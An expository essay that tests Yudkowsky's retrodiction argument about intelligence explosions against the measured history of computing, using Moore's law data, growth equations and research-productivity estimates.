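# Retrodiction as a test of growth models: can a model that rules out an intelligence explosion fit the history of computing?

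## What is the argument, and what record is it about?

Some people expect AI research to run into steadily harder problems, so that AI systems doing that research would never set off runaway progress. The retrodiction argument is that a simple rule of rising difficulty steep enough to prevent runaway progress is also too steep to fit the history of computing. Under that rule, human engineers would have improved computers far more slowly than they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument in a few sentences of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

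In this report, an "intelligence explosion" means runaway AI progress, which keeps accelerating because AI does the research that improves AI. In the extreme mathematical case, growth reaches infinity in a finite time, which known physics does not permit. The phrase goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again.

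Good called the explosion unquestionable. Yudkowsky treats it as a question of quantity and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads, on average, to *k* new neutrons. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if *k* is above one. Yudkowsky calls the view that corresponds to a *k* below one the "intelligence fizzle". On that view, each equal step in ability requires several times as much computing power as the last, so an AI that reinvests its gains gets less and less back. Yudkowsky asks whether any observations bear on this, and the history of chips is one of his candidates.

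Retrodiction means working out what a model implies about past events and checking the model against the record. In *New report*, the post that announced the work, Yudkowsky proposed that each side in the debate write down its growth curves formally and state which ones it thinks past observations have already falsified.

The test applies to a difficulty curve, which shows how the research needed for each further improvement changes as the technology advances. A regular curve follows one simple rule throughout, with no break when AI begins to do research. Past progress is usually measured against Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every 18 to 24 months. People also use the name loosely for similar trends in speed and price.

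Steady doubling is exponential growth, which means the percentage increase is the same every year. In subexponential growth, the percentage increase falls towards zero. If a computer's speed started at one unit and rose by one unit each year, it would grow by 100 per cent in the first year, 50 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

### The exchange with Kurzweil

Yudkowsky introduces the argument with a story about the first time he was in a room with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a chart that extended the historical trend line of Moore's law until a $1,000 computer was as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the same line past the point where minds with a billion times as much computing power existed.

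Kurzweil answered that such minds were what would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that better chips might get harder to make at the same rate as the machines got better at solving problems, so the doubling time would stay the same. Yudkowsky dates this impromptu reply to 2001 and warns against treating it as Kurzweil's settled view, which may have changed since.

Yudkowsky read the same history differently. He argued that chips improve because engineers think, run experiments and build tools, so the pace of improvement should depend on the engineers rather than on calendar time. If engineers thought faster, chips should improve faster than the old trend. He had already pointed out in a 2008 post, *The Weak Inside View*, that all the statistics behind Moore's law come from a period when engineers' neurons ran at one speed.

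The 2013 report illustrates this with an extreme case. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so minds that think a million times faster than people do seem physically possible. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, at least when it didn't have to wait for the outside world. It would be strange if it still needed 18 months to produce its next generation of chips.

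Now suppose that the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. Their first doubling of computing speed takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months' worth of work takes nine months by the calendar, and the one after that takes four and a half. The intervals halve each time and add up to 36 months, at which point computing speed is infinite. (A short differential equation gives the same kind of blow-up.)

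### From forecast to test

So far this is an argument for an explosion. The retrodiction comes from applying it to the past, and Kurzweil's improvised suggestion is a good example. As a regular curve, it means that each doubling takes twice as much thinking as the one before. Engineers who run on the chips also think twice as fast after each doubling, so every doubling takes them 18 calendar months indefinitely and progress doesn't accelerate.

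But a regular curve must also apply to the past, and human engineers did not think faster as their chips got faster. Under the same rule, they would have needed 18 months for the first doubling, three years for the second, six for the third and twelve for the fourth. In 29 years they would have improved computers about twentyfold. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip of 1971 had 2,300 transistors and the Pentium 4, released 29 years later, had 42 million, a gain of about 18,000-fold.

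The example holds the number of engineers fixed as well as their speed, which is a large simplification because chipmakers kept adding researchers. Yudkowsky makes the same argument in general terms through his speaker, who says that any regular curve that averts an explosion will falsely imply that "human engineers should only be able to get subexponential improvements out of computer technology".

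A sceptic could suppose that the difficulty of building better chips rises gently for human engineers and steeply afterwards. Yudkowsky replies that chips would then have to become much harder to build exactly when AIs started doing the research, a coincidence for which he sees no support. Difficulty might well jump at some random later date, but the AIs would still get whatever improvement was available before the jump.

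Yudkowsky gives these lines to an imagined speaker, introducing them with "You might say something like". He takes the series as a hint and draws a qualitative prediction from it: if chips follow Moore's law while researchers think at a constant speed, then researchers who run on chips should produce a new trend well above the old one. He does not offer 36 months as an estimate, and he allows that real growth might not follow the shape of the series even roughly before it ran into physical limits.

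He also concedes that the difficulty curve is hard to observe, since people have measured how fast engineers moved along it rather than the curve itself. Intel may even have set the growth of its research budget so that chips arrived on the schedule the industry expected, in which case a smooth Moore's law could conceal a very uneven curve. An imagined opponent in the report goes further and argues that "difficulty" and "knowledge" are made-up quantities, while anyone can count transistors. This objection is part of a wider dispute over whether to forecast from measured trends (the "outside view") or from their underlying causes, as the Lucas critique in economics recommends.

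### Older versions of the thought experiment

The accelerating series is much older than the test Yudkowsky built on it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls it the "speed explosion" and credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set it out in 1985. Chalmers also quotes a version Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, in which the doubling time shrinks from two years to one year, six months, three months and so on.

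Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion from Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could in principle get faster without getting smarter, or the reverse. The series of shrinking intervals concerns only speed. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a blog post from his long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (2008) works through the case of faster researchers in detail. He complains that this case leaves out better-designed minds, which he expected to matter more.

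The post answers the objection, still a natural one, that Moore's law must already be self-reinforcing because engineers design chips on computers. Yudkowsky asked how much the pace would change if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, or were given sealed ones from 2018. He guessed that it would change very little, perhaps to a doubling every nineteen or seventeen months instead of eighteen, because the engineers' computers were not what limited their progress.

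A commenter objected that nobody could design and simulate a chip with a billion transistors on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link old machines together and hardly notice the cost. Neither had figures from inside Intel, and Yudkowsky said he was guessing. The answer matters for the later argument because, if better computers were speeding up the engineers all along, the engineers of the past did not work at a constant speed either.

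Engineers who run on computers create much stronger feedback than engineers who only use them. In the post, everyone on Earth is an upload, a human mind copied into software, including the engineers and the people who buy the chips and pay for the factories. Yudkowsky assumes that robots speed up on the same schedule, so that experiments and manufacturing keep pace with thought, and that chips have not reached physical limits.

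Progress then depends on subjective time, the time the researchers experience. If these uploads run on chips from six doublings ahead, their growth as seen from outside speeds up 64-fold. Stalls also become shorter in outside time. If chip design needs ten fruitless years of work before the next breakthrough, researchers running at 64 times human speed get through them in about eight weeks.

In the part of the post most useful for judging the 2013 argument, Yudkowsky admits that the measurements do not decide whether progress was exponential in calendar time or in the time researchers spend working. Both descriptions fit the observed history equally well, because human engineers take a year to gain a year of experience. He prefers the second because of what people know about cause and effect. The record can therefore count against a difficulty curve only for someone who already accepts researchers'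 time as the right clock. That premise seems modest, but it is a claim about causes that data on chip speeds cannot establish.

In the comments, Hanson objected that the model was extremely stark and left out the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models.

### The measured record

Moore's law in the strict sense is about the number of transistors, but researchers who ran on chips would care how much computing the chips did. The economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) measured the computing performance of 253 devices, from early calculators to microprocessors. One unit on its scale is roughly the performance of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Performance had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard.

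Measured in doublings, that spread is only about 41 against 46, so it makes little difference to the retrodiction argument. The index has other weaknesses. The tasks used to build it change with the machines, from simple addition on early calculators to suites of complex programs on modern computers, and it leaves out the contributions of software and networks.

Nordhaus finds a major break in the trend around the Second World War, so the growth was not one smooth exponential. In an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), he puts average performance growth since 1900 at 30 to 35 per cent a year, but the total improvement over the century before the war at perhaps tenfold. Nearly all of the trillionfold gain must therefore have come after about 1940. Spread evenly from then to 2000, it amounts to a doubling every 17 to 20 months, so the 18 months in Yudkowsky's series is a reasonable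 approximation for that period.

The break means that the curve is not perfectly regular. When electronics replaced mechanical calculators, either the next improvement suddenly became easier to find or people suddenly put much more effort into finding it. A sceptic can cite this as a precedent for irregularity, although progress sped up here.

Transistor counts grew more slowly than Nordhaus's measure of performance over the same decades. From 1971 to 2000 they grew by 34 per cent a year, compounded continuously, which means they doubled about every two years. Yudkowsky reported in 2013 that the number of transistors per square centimetre was still growing on trend. The matching trend in serial speed, the rate at which a processor carries out one step after another, had broken down in 2004.

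Until about 2004, a chip's power consumption depended on its area and not on how many transistors it held, a regularity called Dennard scaling. Manufacturers could double the transistors in the same area without raising the power. When Dennard scaling ended, heat kept clock speeds from rising further, so manufacturers put more processor cores on each chip instead.

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton extended Nordhaus's series to 2022. For central processors, they used industry benchmarks, which lean towards high-end servers. Scores for speed on a single task improved more slowly after about 2005. Scores for the number of tasks completed in a given time kept roughly their old pace until about 2015 and then slowed as well. Both kinds of score grew around a hundredfold from 2000, which is slower than Moore's law. When graphics processors and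 cloud computing are included, the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed.

The doubling times in this table come from arithmetic on the growth figures, with Nordhaus's twentieth century split at 1940.

| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing performance per dollar or unit of labour (Nordhaus) | Century before the Second World War | About 10-fold | About 30 years |
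| The same | About 1940 to 2000 | 100 billion-fold to 5 trillion-fold | 17 to 20 months |
| Transistors per logic chip (*Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*) | 1971 to 2000 | About 18,000-fold | About 2 years |
| Benchmark performance of processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 2000 to about 2022 | About 100-fold | A little over 3 years |

The gap between the two kinds of benchmark score matters for the thought experiment because extra cores let more minds run at once, but speed up a single mind only if its work can be divided among them. Yudkowsky noticed this in 2008 and assumed that uploads could keep gaining speed from parallel chips, because brains are highly parallel and the uploads would not yet be running on fully parallel machines. Without that assumption, the series of 18, nine and four and a half months overstates how quickly researchers on post-2004 chips would speed up.

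The slowdown since the mid-2010s also gives the other side some support, though weak so far, because subexponential growth has a falling percentage rate. The slow period in Coyle and Hampton's data lasts only seven or eight years, after about seventy years of fast growth. Chip technology nearing its physical limits explains such a late slowdown better than a single growth rule in force since 1940 does.

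## Does the conclusion follow if research effort was constant?

Suppose a fixed number of engineers, thinking at a fixed speed, had produced the whole history of chips. Chipmakers in fact kept hiring, but assuming constant effort lets us test the argument's logic before correcting its inputs. The logic holds, but only in one direction, and it requires a stricter definition of "regular" than "following one simple rule".

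The mathematics uses a single function, R(y), which *Sustained Strong Recursion* calls the research curve. It gives the speed of computers after researchers have spent y years of subjective time improving them. A speed of 1 means that a chip runs a digital researcher at human pace. A difficulty curve holds the same information in reverse.

Human researchers live through one subjective year per calendar year. For them y equals calendar time t, and the historical record of computer speed is simply R(t). Researchers who run on chips of speed R(y) live through R(y) subjective years in each calendar year, so

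dy/dt = R(y).

This equation turns any account of the human past into a forecast for researchers who run on their own chips.

### Steady doubling

If speed doubles with every 18 months of research, then R(y) = e^(ky), where k is ln 2 divided by 18 months, or about 3.9 per cent a month. Starting from a speed of 1, the equation has the solution

speed = 1/(1 − kt).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/k, so speed becomes infinite then. Since 1/k is 18/ln 2, that date is about 26 months away.

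The series of 18 months, nine, four and a half and so on adds up to 36 months, while the equation gives 26. Yudkowsky presents them side by side, but they differ in when researchers upgrade their chips. The series assumes that researchers keep their old chips until a whole doubling is complete, whereas the equation assumes that they benefit from every improvement as soon as they make it. Under the equation, the first doubling therefore takes 13 months rather than 18, and the second takes six and a half. Researchers who upgraded twice per doubling would need about 31 months in total, and those who upgraded after every subjective month would need 26 and a half.

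The roboticist Hans Moravec had already solved the same equation in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each unit added to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. Under this assumption, a constant number of unaided humans produces an ordinary Moore's law, while computers doing the work alone make computer speed reach infinity in a finite time.

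Moravec thought a mixture was more realistic, with humans working at their old pace while computers gradually overtake them. If the doubling time is 18 months, then about ten years before the blow-up computers contribute 1 per cent as much research as humans do, and growth is only 1 per cent faster than the old trend. When the two contributions are equal, growth is twice as fast as the trend and the blow-up is 18 months away. The years before an explosion would therefore also show a long record of steady doubling.

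### When growth accelerates

For a general curve, each subjective year of work raises speed by the curve's slope, R'(y). Researchers on the chips complete R(y) subjective years per calendar year, so speed rises by R'(y) × R(y) per calendar year. Dividing by the current speed, R(y), gives a percentage growth rate of R'(y).

So the number of units of speed that human researchers would add in a year becomes the annual growth rate of speed with digital researchers, compounded continuously. If humans would add half a unit a year at some point on the curve, speed grows at 50 per cent a year with digital researchers at the same point. If humans would add five units, it grows at 500 per cent a year.

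Growth accelerates wherever the slope of R is rising. It does not accelerate only if R is a straight line or bends downwards. A straight line gives digital researchers steady exponential growth because its slope is constant.

Kurzweil's improvised suggestion is this straight line. It assumes that digital researchers upgrade once per doubling, which gives a steady doubling time of 18 months. If they upgrade continuously, each doubling takes about 12.5 months.

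Any curve on which digital researchers never accelerate must lie on or below a straight line. Human engineers would then have achieved linear improvement at best under constant effort. This result is stronger than Yudkowsky's "subexponential", and it makes the test very lopsided.

If speed had doubled in the 18 months after the start of 1970 and then kept rising by the same amount every 18 months, it would have grown about 30-fold by 2013. If it had instead doubled every 18 months, it would have grown about 400 million-fold. Even doubling every two years, as transistor counts did between 1971 and 2000, would have produced about three million-fold growth.

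Making the straight line steeper would not make it fit the historical record. Nothing requires the first doubling to take 18 months, but a line steep enough to reach 400 million-fold after 43 years would imply that computer speed doubled in the first three seconds. It would also predict the same absolute gain in 1970 as in 2012, and growth of only a few per cent a year by the end, neither of which matches the record.

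### Acceleration without infinity

Growth can accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any finite date. Suppose that each generation of chips takes 18 subjective months to design. If successive generations run at speeds 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the calendar times are 18, nine, six and four and a half months. The sum of these times grows without limit, so speed never becomes infinite. If the speeds are instead 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the times add up to just under 30 months, and speed becomes infinite at that point.

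In the continuous version, an integral replaces the series. Each subjective year takes 1/R(y) calendar years, so the calendar time needed for an unlimited amount of research is the integral of 1/R(y) over all future y. If that integral is finite and R has no ceiling, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. If the integral is infinite, there is no such date.

The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the blow-up condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies the same test, which mathematicians call Osgood's criterion, to AI capability in general.

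The table shows the results of both tests for five curves, each shifted and scaled to start at a speed of 1 and double in the first 18 months. C is the date of the blow-up.

| Shape of R(y) | Human gain in 43 years | Speed when researchers run on the chips | Does growth accelerate? | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log y | About 5-fold | Roughly log t | No, it slows | No |
| y | About 30-fold | Exponential | No, it is steady | No |
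| y log y | About 50-fold | Roughly double exponential | Yes | No |
| y² | About 170-fold | In proportion to 1/(C − t)² | Yes | Yes |
| e^y | About 400 million-fold | In proportion to 1/(C − t) | Yes | Yes |

In the logarithmic case, digital researchers still do better than humans would once the chips run them faster than human pace, because they then get through more than a year of work each year. Their lead may be small, however. Yudkowsky wrote under the 2008 post that with sublinear returns the closed loop would be slower than the original process, but that is true only while the chips run researchers below human pace.

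The y log y case shows that growth can accelerate without blowing up. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, which is called double exponential growth, but speed stays finite at every date. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred an equation of this kind in 2003 because it avoids infinity.

A small change to the equation can turn accelerating growth into infinite growth. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that squaring the logarithm is enough to restore the infinity. Any power of y above one is also enough, although the infinity comes later as the power approaches one. From the same starting point, a power of 1.01 takes 100 times as long to blow up as a power of two.

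Ord argues that the gap is much wider in practice. Each trip round a real feedback loop takes some time, and he doubts that this "generation time" can fall to zero. If it has a minimum above zero, only finitely many improvements fit into a finite period, so growth can't become infinite in that period, however large each improvement is.

Suppose that a new generation of chips could never take less than one calendar month. Successive doublings in speed would take 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 and just over 1 month, for a 32-fold rise in a little under three years. Speed would then double every month. The growth rate would stop rising and speed would no longer approach infinity in a finite time, but computers would still be improving about 4,000-fold a year.

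If "averting an explosion" means only that speed never becomes infinite, a minimum generation time is enough to avert one, with no change to the difficulty curve. Such a minimum also fits a human past in which generations took much longer than that. The retrodiction argument cannot rule this out, because it concerns only difficulty. It is stronger against the claim that AI researchers would never speed up progress beyond the human trend.

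### A subexponential past can still explode

The argument shows that if a regular curve averts acceleration, past growth must have been subexponential. The converse is false, and the quadratic curve is a counterexample. If computers had improved quadratically, their speed would have grown by about 55 per cent a year in 1970 but only about 4 per cent in 2013, and progress would have seemed to be slowing. But the slope of the curve would still have been rising, so researchers who moved onto the chips would have sped up towards infinity.

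A subexponential curve can also be much steeper than a quadratic. A tenth-power curve that doubled in the first 18 months would have produced a gain of about 70,000-fold over the 43 years, several thousand times less than steady doubling. This curve also blows up. A sceptic therefore needs evidence that the underlying curve is linear or flatter, not just that Moore's law has become subexponential.

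But some curves explode much sooner than others. Suppose that researchers moved onto chips in 2013, and that those chips ran them at exactly human pace. On the exponential curve, speed would become infinite 26 months later, whatever the date of the move. On the quadratic curve, it would take about 47 years, and the first doubling would take nearly 14. Human researchers would have needed about 19 years for the same doubling, so the early speed-up would be modest. Progress could therefore stay fairly ordinary for a generation, even on a curve that passes the mathematical test for an explosion.

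### What "regular" has to exclude

The argument depends heavily on regularity, because a curve can change after the point humans have reached. In the ten-year stall from *Sustained Strong Recursion*, for example, R(y) is flat, so digital researchers make no gains until they get through it.

A flat stretch of finite length adds a finite amount of calendar time, so it delays a blow-up but doesn't prevent it. A permanent flat stretch, or ceiling, prevents it.

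Either kind of flat stretch could begin just after the present and still be consistent with the human record. Yudkowsky's objection about coincidence is reasonable when a break is added only to save a theory, but a curve can also level off without any break in its formula.

An S-shaped logistic curve follows one short equation throughout. Suppose its ceiling is a million times the speed at which AI takes over the research. Human researchers would have seen steady doubling to within about one part in a million. With digital researchers, growth would accelerate through roughly 19 more doublings, until speed reached half the ceiling, and would then slow and stop. Such a curve fits the exponential past and rules out infinite growth, but it still allows a very large explosion first.

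"One simple rule" is therefore too weak a definition for the argument, which requires a curve that has no flat stretches or ceilings and whose slope either rises throughout or never rises. With that restriction, the inference is sound, because if digital researchers would not accelerate, the slope never rises, and humans working at constant effort could have made at most linear progress.

The restriction is an assumption about the unexplored part of the curve, and the record cannot establish it. Jafari and colleagues propose measuring how quickly improvement rises with capability and treating a more than proportional rise as a warning of runaway growth. Ord accepts such measurements as evidence but stresses that the blow-up condition concerns the whole curve. Growth can be slow over one range and faster later, or the reverse, so a finite set of observations can settle whether growth will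 blow up only if the shape of the curve is already assumed.

### Were the engineers working at constant speed?

Even with a fixed number of engineers, subjective time measures their work properly only if better computers did not already make them more productive. If research had always sped up in full proportion to chip speed, the feedback loop would have been closed all along. An exponential record would then imply that R is a straight line, which would lead to continued exponential growth.

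Partial feedback does not help the sceptic in this way. If computers a hundred times faster made engineers only ten times as productive, the same exponential record would imply a quadratic curve, and researchers who gained the full benefit of faster chips would still accelerate along it. Yudkowsky guesses that engineers given computers from ten years in the future would take 17 months per doubling instead of 18. That implies feedback so weak that the curve remains almost exponential.

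A commenter named Jed, who said he had worked at Intel for years, thought the feedback was much stronger. He wrote that finding and fixing the paths that limit a chip's speed depended on physical simulations, and that computing power usually limited the quality of those simulations. He estimated that computers from ten years in the future would let Intel run its design cycles hundreds of times faster. That would make the feedback at least proportional to computing power, but his estimate covered only chip design. He assumed no effect on manufacturing processes, which determine how many transistors fit on a chip, because much of the physical experimentation would go no faster.

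## What changes when the growth of research effort is counted?

Yudkowsky's claim, as he worded it, fails once a model accounts for the growth of chipmakers' research effort. A model in which progress gets steeply harder can rule out an explosion and still fit past exponential growth if research effort grew fast enough. Whether the history of chips is evidence against such a model therefore depends on how fast effort actually grew.

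### A model with growing effort

Economists already had a model for this, called semi-endogenous growth. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 because growth in the American economy had stayed roughly steady for decades while the number of researchers multiplied. In the model, research drives progress, but the long-run pace depends on how fast the research workforce grows, which is usually determined by factors outside the model. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) connects this view to the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else.

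For chips, let A be the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and let S be research effort in a given year. The model is

dA/dt = θ S^λ A^(1−β).

The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because several teams work on the same idea.

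The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly difficulty rises. If β is zero, a fixed team raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, a team that manages 10 per cent a year today will manage only 5 per cent once the technology is twice as good.

If research effort stays constant, A follows a power law in the model and is proportional to t^(1/β) after many years. The curve is quadratic when β is 0.5 and a straight line when β is 1. Yudkowsky had this kind of subexponential past in mind.

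If research effort S grows by a steady percentage each year, the extra researchers speed progress up while rising difficulty slows it down. The two effects balance when A grows λ/β times as fast as S, and A's growth rate settles at that level wherever it starts. Past progress therefore looks exponential for any positive β, however large.

If AIs do the research and run on the chips they improve, S rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It keeps rising if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls towards zero if λ is smaller. So the outcome depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β. When effort grows at a steady rate, r is also the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort, so researchers can estimate it from historical data.

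A counterexample to the 2013 wording has a λ of 1 and a β of 2, which makes r 0.5. If research effort doubled every year, the technology level A would double every two years, as transistor counts did. If AIs running on the chips then took over the research, A would rise by the same absolute amount each year, and its percentage growth would fall toward zero. This regular curve averts an explosion but still retrodicts exponential progress by human engineers.

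The example could not have happened, though, because research effort that doubled every year would have grown about nine trillion-fold between 1971 and 2014. Any r below 1 has the same problem to some degree, since it requires effort to have grown faster than the technology.

Yudkowsky knew that this had not happened. Five pages before the "falsely retrodict" sentence, he lists facts that might bear on the question. One is that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours and inflation-adjusted money into each generation of processors, but computing power doubled faster than the investment did. In a footnote he credits Carl Shulman with observing that Intel "does not employ 343 million people". The report therefore already contained the premise that the argument needs, but without any figures.

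### How much research went into Moore's law

The figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which measures output by the density of transistors on a chip. The paper takes Moore's law to mean that density doubles every two years, or grows about 35 per cent a year compounded continuously, and treats that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014.

To measure research effort, the economists added up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers worldwide. Some of these firms, such as IBM and Samsung, also make many other products, so they used patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is the number of graduates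 the money could have hired each year.

Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by wages, even though firms also buy equipment and materials, because they wanted to test whether a constant number of people can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate. That test needs an input measured in people. Dividing by wages also gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. When they divided by GDP per person instead, the results were similar.

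The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, or about 6.8 per cent a year, while density kept growing at the same assumed rate. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much percentage growth as a researcher in 1971. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) again put the increase at more than 18-fold in the journal version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

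The working paper also estimates β, with λ set to 1. Research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while density grew by 35 per cent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. This is the lowest value for any field in which research productivity fell. For corn, β is between 4.5 and 7.2, depending on which research is counted. For the American economy as a whole, it is 3.4, with technology measured by total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

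This ranking is based on how much research productivity falls with each doubling, rather than each year. Each time chip density doubled, research productivity fell by about 13 per cent, whereas a doubling of total factor productivity would cut it by about 90 per cent. The yearly decline was faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, where it was about 5 per cent, because chip technology improved more than 20 times as fast.

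Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips explains the pattern. Chips are useful almost everywhere, so firms kept adding researchers even as each one achieved less.

With λ at 1, these estimates imply an r of about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. If total research effort rose only in proportion to total factor productivity, the economy's growth would fade. Chip progress would accelerate if chip research effort rose in proportion to the level of chip technology.

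### The repaired argument

The retrodiction argument now works if reworded. If r is 1 or less and the same rule holds throughout, human engineers should have improved chips by no larger a factor than their effort grew, apart from any head start they had in 1971. Effort grew 18-fold, but chip density grew about three million-fold.

Faster initial growth cannot close that gap. Suppose that λ and β were both 1, but that chips were already improving by 35 per cent a year in 1971 because easy discoveries were still available. By 2014 chips would have improved about 90-fold, and their rate of improvement would have slowed to 7 per cent a year.

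The technology improved three million-fold, which is about 21.5 doublings, while research effort grew 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of roughly 5. This is an average over the whole period, and r could have varied within it.

The choice of λ does not affect the estimate. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation with a λ of 0.75, assuming that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Research productivity then fell by only 5.1 per cent a year, which lowers β in the same proportion as λ and leaves r unchanged.

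An r of 5 means that each doubling of density took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Kurzweil's improvised suggestion to Yudkowsky was that each doubling would take twice as much research as the last, which corresponds to an r of 1. Difficulty did rise historically, but much more slowly than that.

The rising difficulty of making chips changes Yudkowsky's shrinking series surprisingly little. Suppose that the first doubling takes 24 months, that the researchers run twice as fast after each doubling, and that each doubling needs 14 per cent more work than the last. The second doubling then takes just under 14 months instead of 12, and the third takes about eight. The whole series adds up to 56 months, compared with 48 if difficulty had not risen, so the blow-up comes eight months later. This is an idealised setting in which nothing except thinking holds the researchers up.

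However, a constant team would not have kept up the steady doubling that the original series assumes. According to the model, if chipmakers had frozen their effort at its 1971 level, density would have grown about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three million-fold, and its growth rate would have fallen to 9 per cent a year. This growth is subexponential, roughly a fifth-power curve, but it is steep enough that progress would accelerate once the researchers run on the chips.

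### Thorstad's use of the same figures

The 18-fold figure also appears in the case against an explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are warier and live in deeper water, so each catch takes longer.

Thorstad gives several examples of falling research productivity. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Moore's law held despite an 18-fold fall in research productivity only because the industry vastly increased the labour and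 capital it devoted to research.

He doubts that AI researchers would escape this trend. They might master a large body of existing knowledge more easily than people do, but he regards the fishing-out of ideas as a feature "of problems, not agents". He argues that even a slow decline would become very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement.

The difficulty of research does compound, but the chip figures don't support the conclusion he draws from it. If each doubling takes 14 per cent more research than the last, then after 20 doublings the next one takes about 15 times as much. By then, researchers running on the chips would have about a million times as much computing power. Difficulty would grow faster than their computing power only if it more than doubled with every doubling of the technology.

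Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "research productivity". Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage, and they admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. The same percentage gain adds far more transistors to a modern chip than to an early one. If output is measured as the number of transistors added to a chip each year, output per researcher rose about 165,000-fold between 1971 and 2014.

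The growth of a feedback loop depends on the absolute measure. With λ at 1, an r of 1 means that each unit of effort always adds the same number of units to the technology. If that number falls, the percentage growth of researchers who run on the technology keeps slowing. If the number rises, as it did for chips, their growth accelerates.

Thorstad's argument is stronger against anyone who expects a fixed research team to sustain exponential progress. It also concerns the general intelligence of AI systems, which may not improve as readily as transistor density. Corn breeding has an r of about 0.2 or less, and if making AI more intelligent were more like that than like shrinking transistors, his conclusion would follow. But Moore's law would then be an odd example to choose, because it has the highest returns of the fields where Bloom and colleagues found that research became less productive.

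He also cites forecasters who think that Moore's law is ending or has already ended. A physical ceiling would stop an explosion in chip density, but an r of 5 is compatible with rapid acceleration until that point. Progress can also slow without a ceiling being near, because in the semi-endogenous model it slows when effort stops growing fast enough. Bloom and colleagues call this a "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

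It's also unclear how much of the measured decline comes from the problems getting harder. Bloom and colleagues mention two other possible causes: a shift by established firms towards research that only protects their market position, and a decline in spending on basic research. Yudkowsky suspected that, in science generally, social factors dilute the average researcher's contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive. If causes like these account for part of the 18-fold fall, the problems in chip research got harder even more slowly than a β of 0.2 suggests.

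### Which inputs count?

The estimate that r is 5 is only as reliable as the 18-fold figure for growth in research effort. Since r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort, counting any input that grew faster than the measured one would lower r. For r to be 1, total research input would have had to grow by about 35 per cent a year, as fast as density.

Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of adding up research spending. A narrow count, which uses each firm's patents to estimate how much of its research is relevant to semiconductors and includes only that part, gives an 8-fold rise. A broader count, which halves the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms specialising in memory and other chips, gives a 26-fold rise. Counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives a 352-fold rise, and even then r is about 2.5.

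The last count greatly overstates the growth of the field. Intel was a young company in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 per cent of the semiconductor research in the economists' estimate. Most of its later growth came from gaining a larger share of the industry, and its engineers could learn from work done elsewhere. Records may also miss some of the research at firms that have since disappeared. In that case, effort grew more slowly than recorded and the true r is higher.

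Fabrication plants, the factories that make chips, are a more serious omission. Companies usually record the cost of building them separately from research spending, although engineers learn a lot about a manufacturing process by running it. Yudkowsky includes money for plants in his remark about Intel and still says computing power grew faster, but he gives no numbers. If total spending, including plants, had doubled every four years, r would be 2, and if it had doubled every three years, r would be 1.5.

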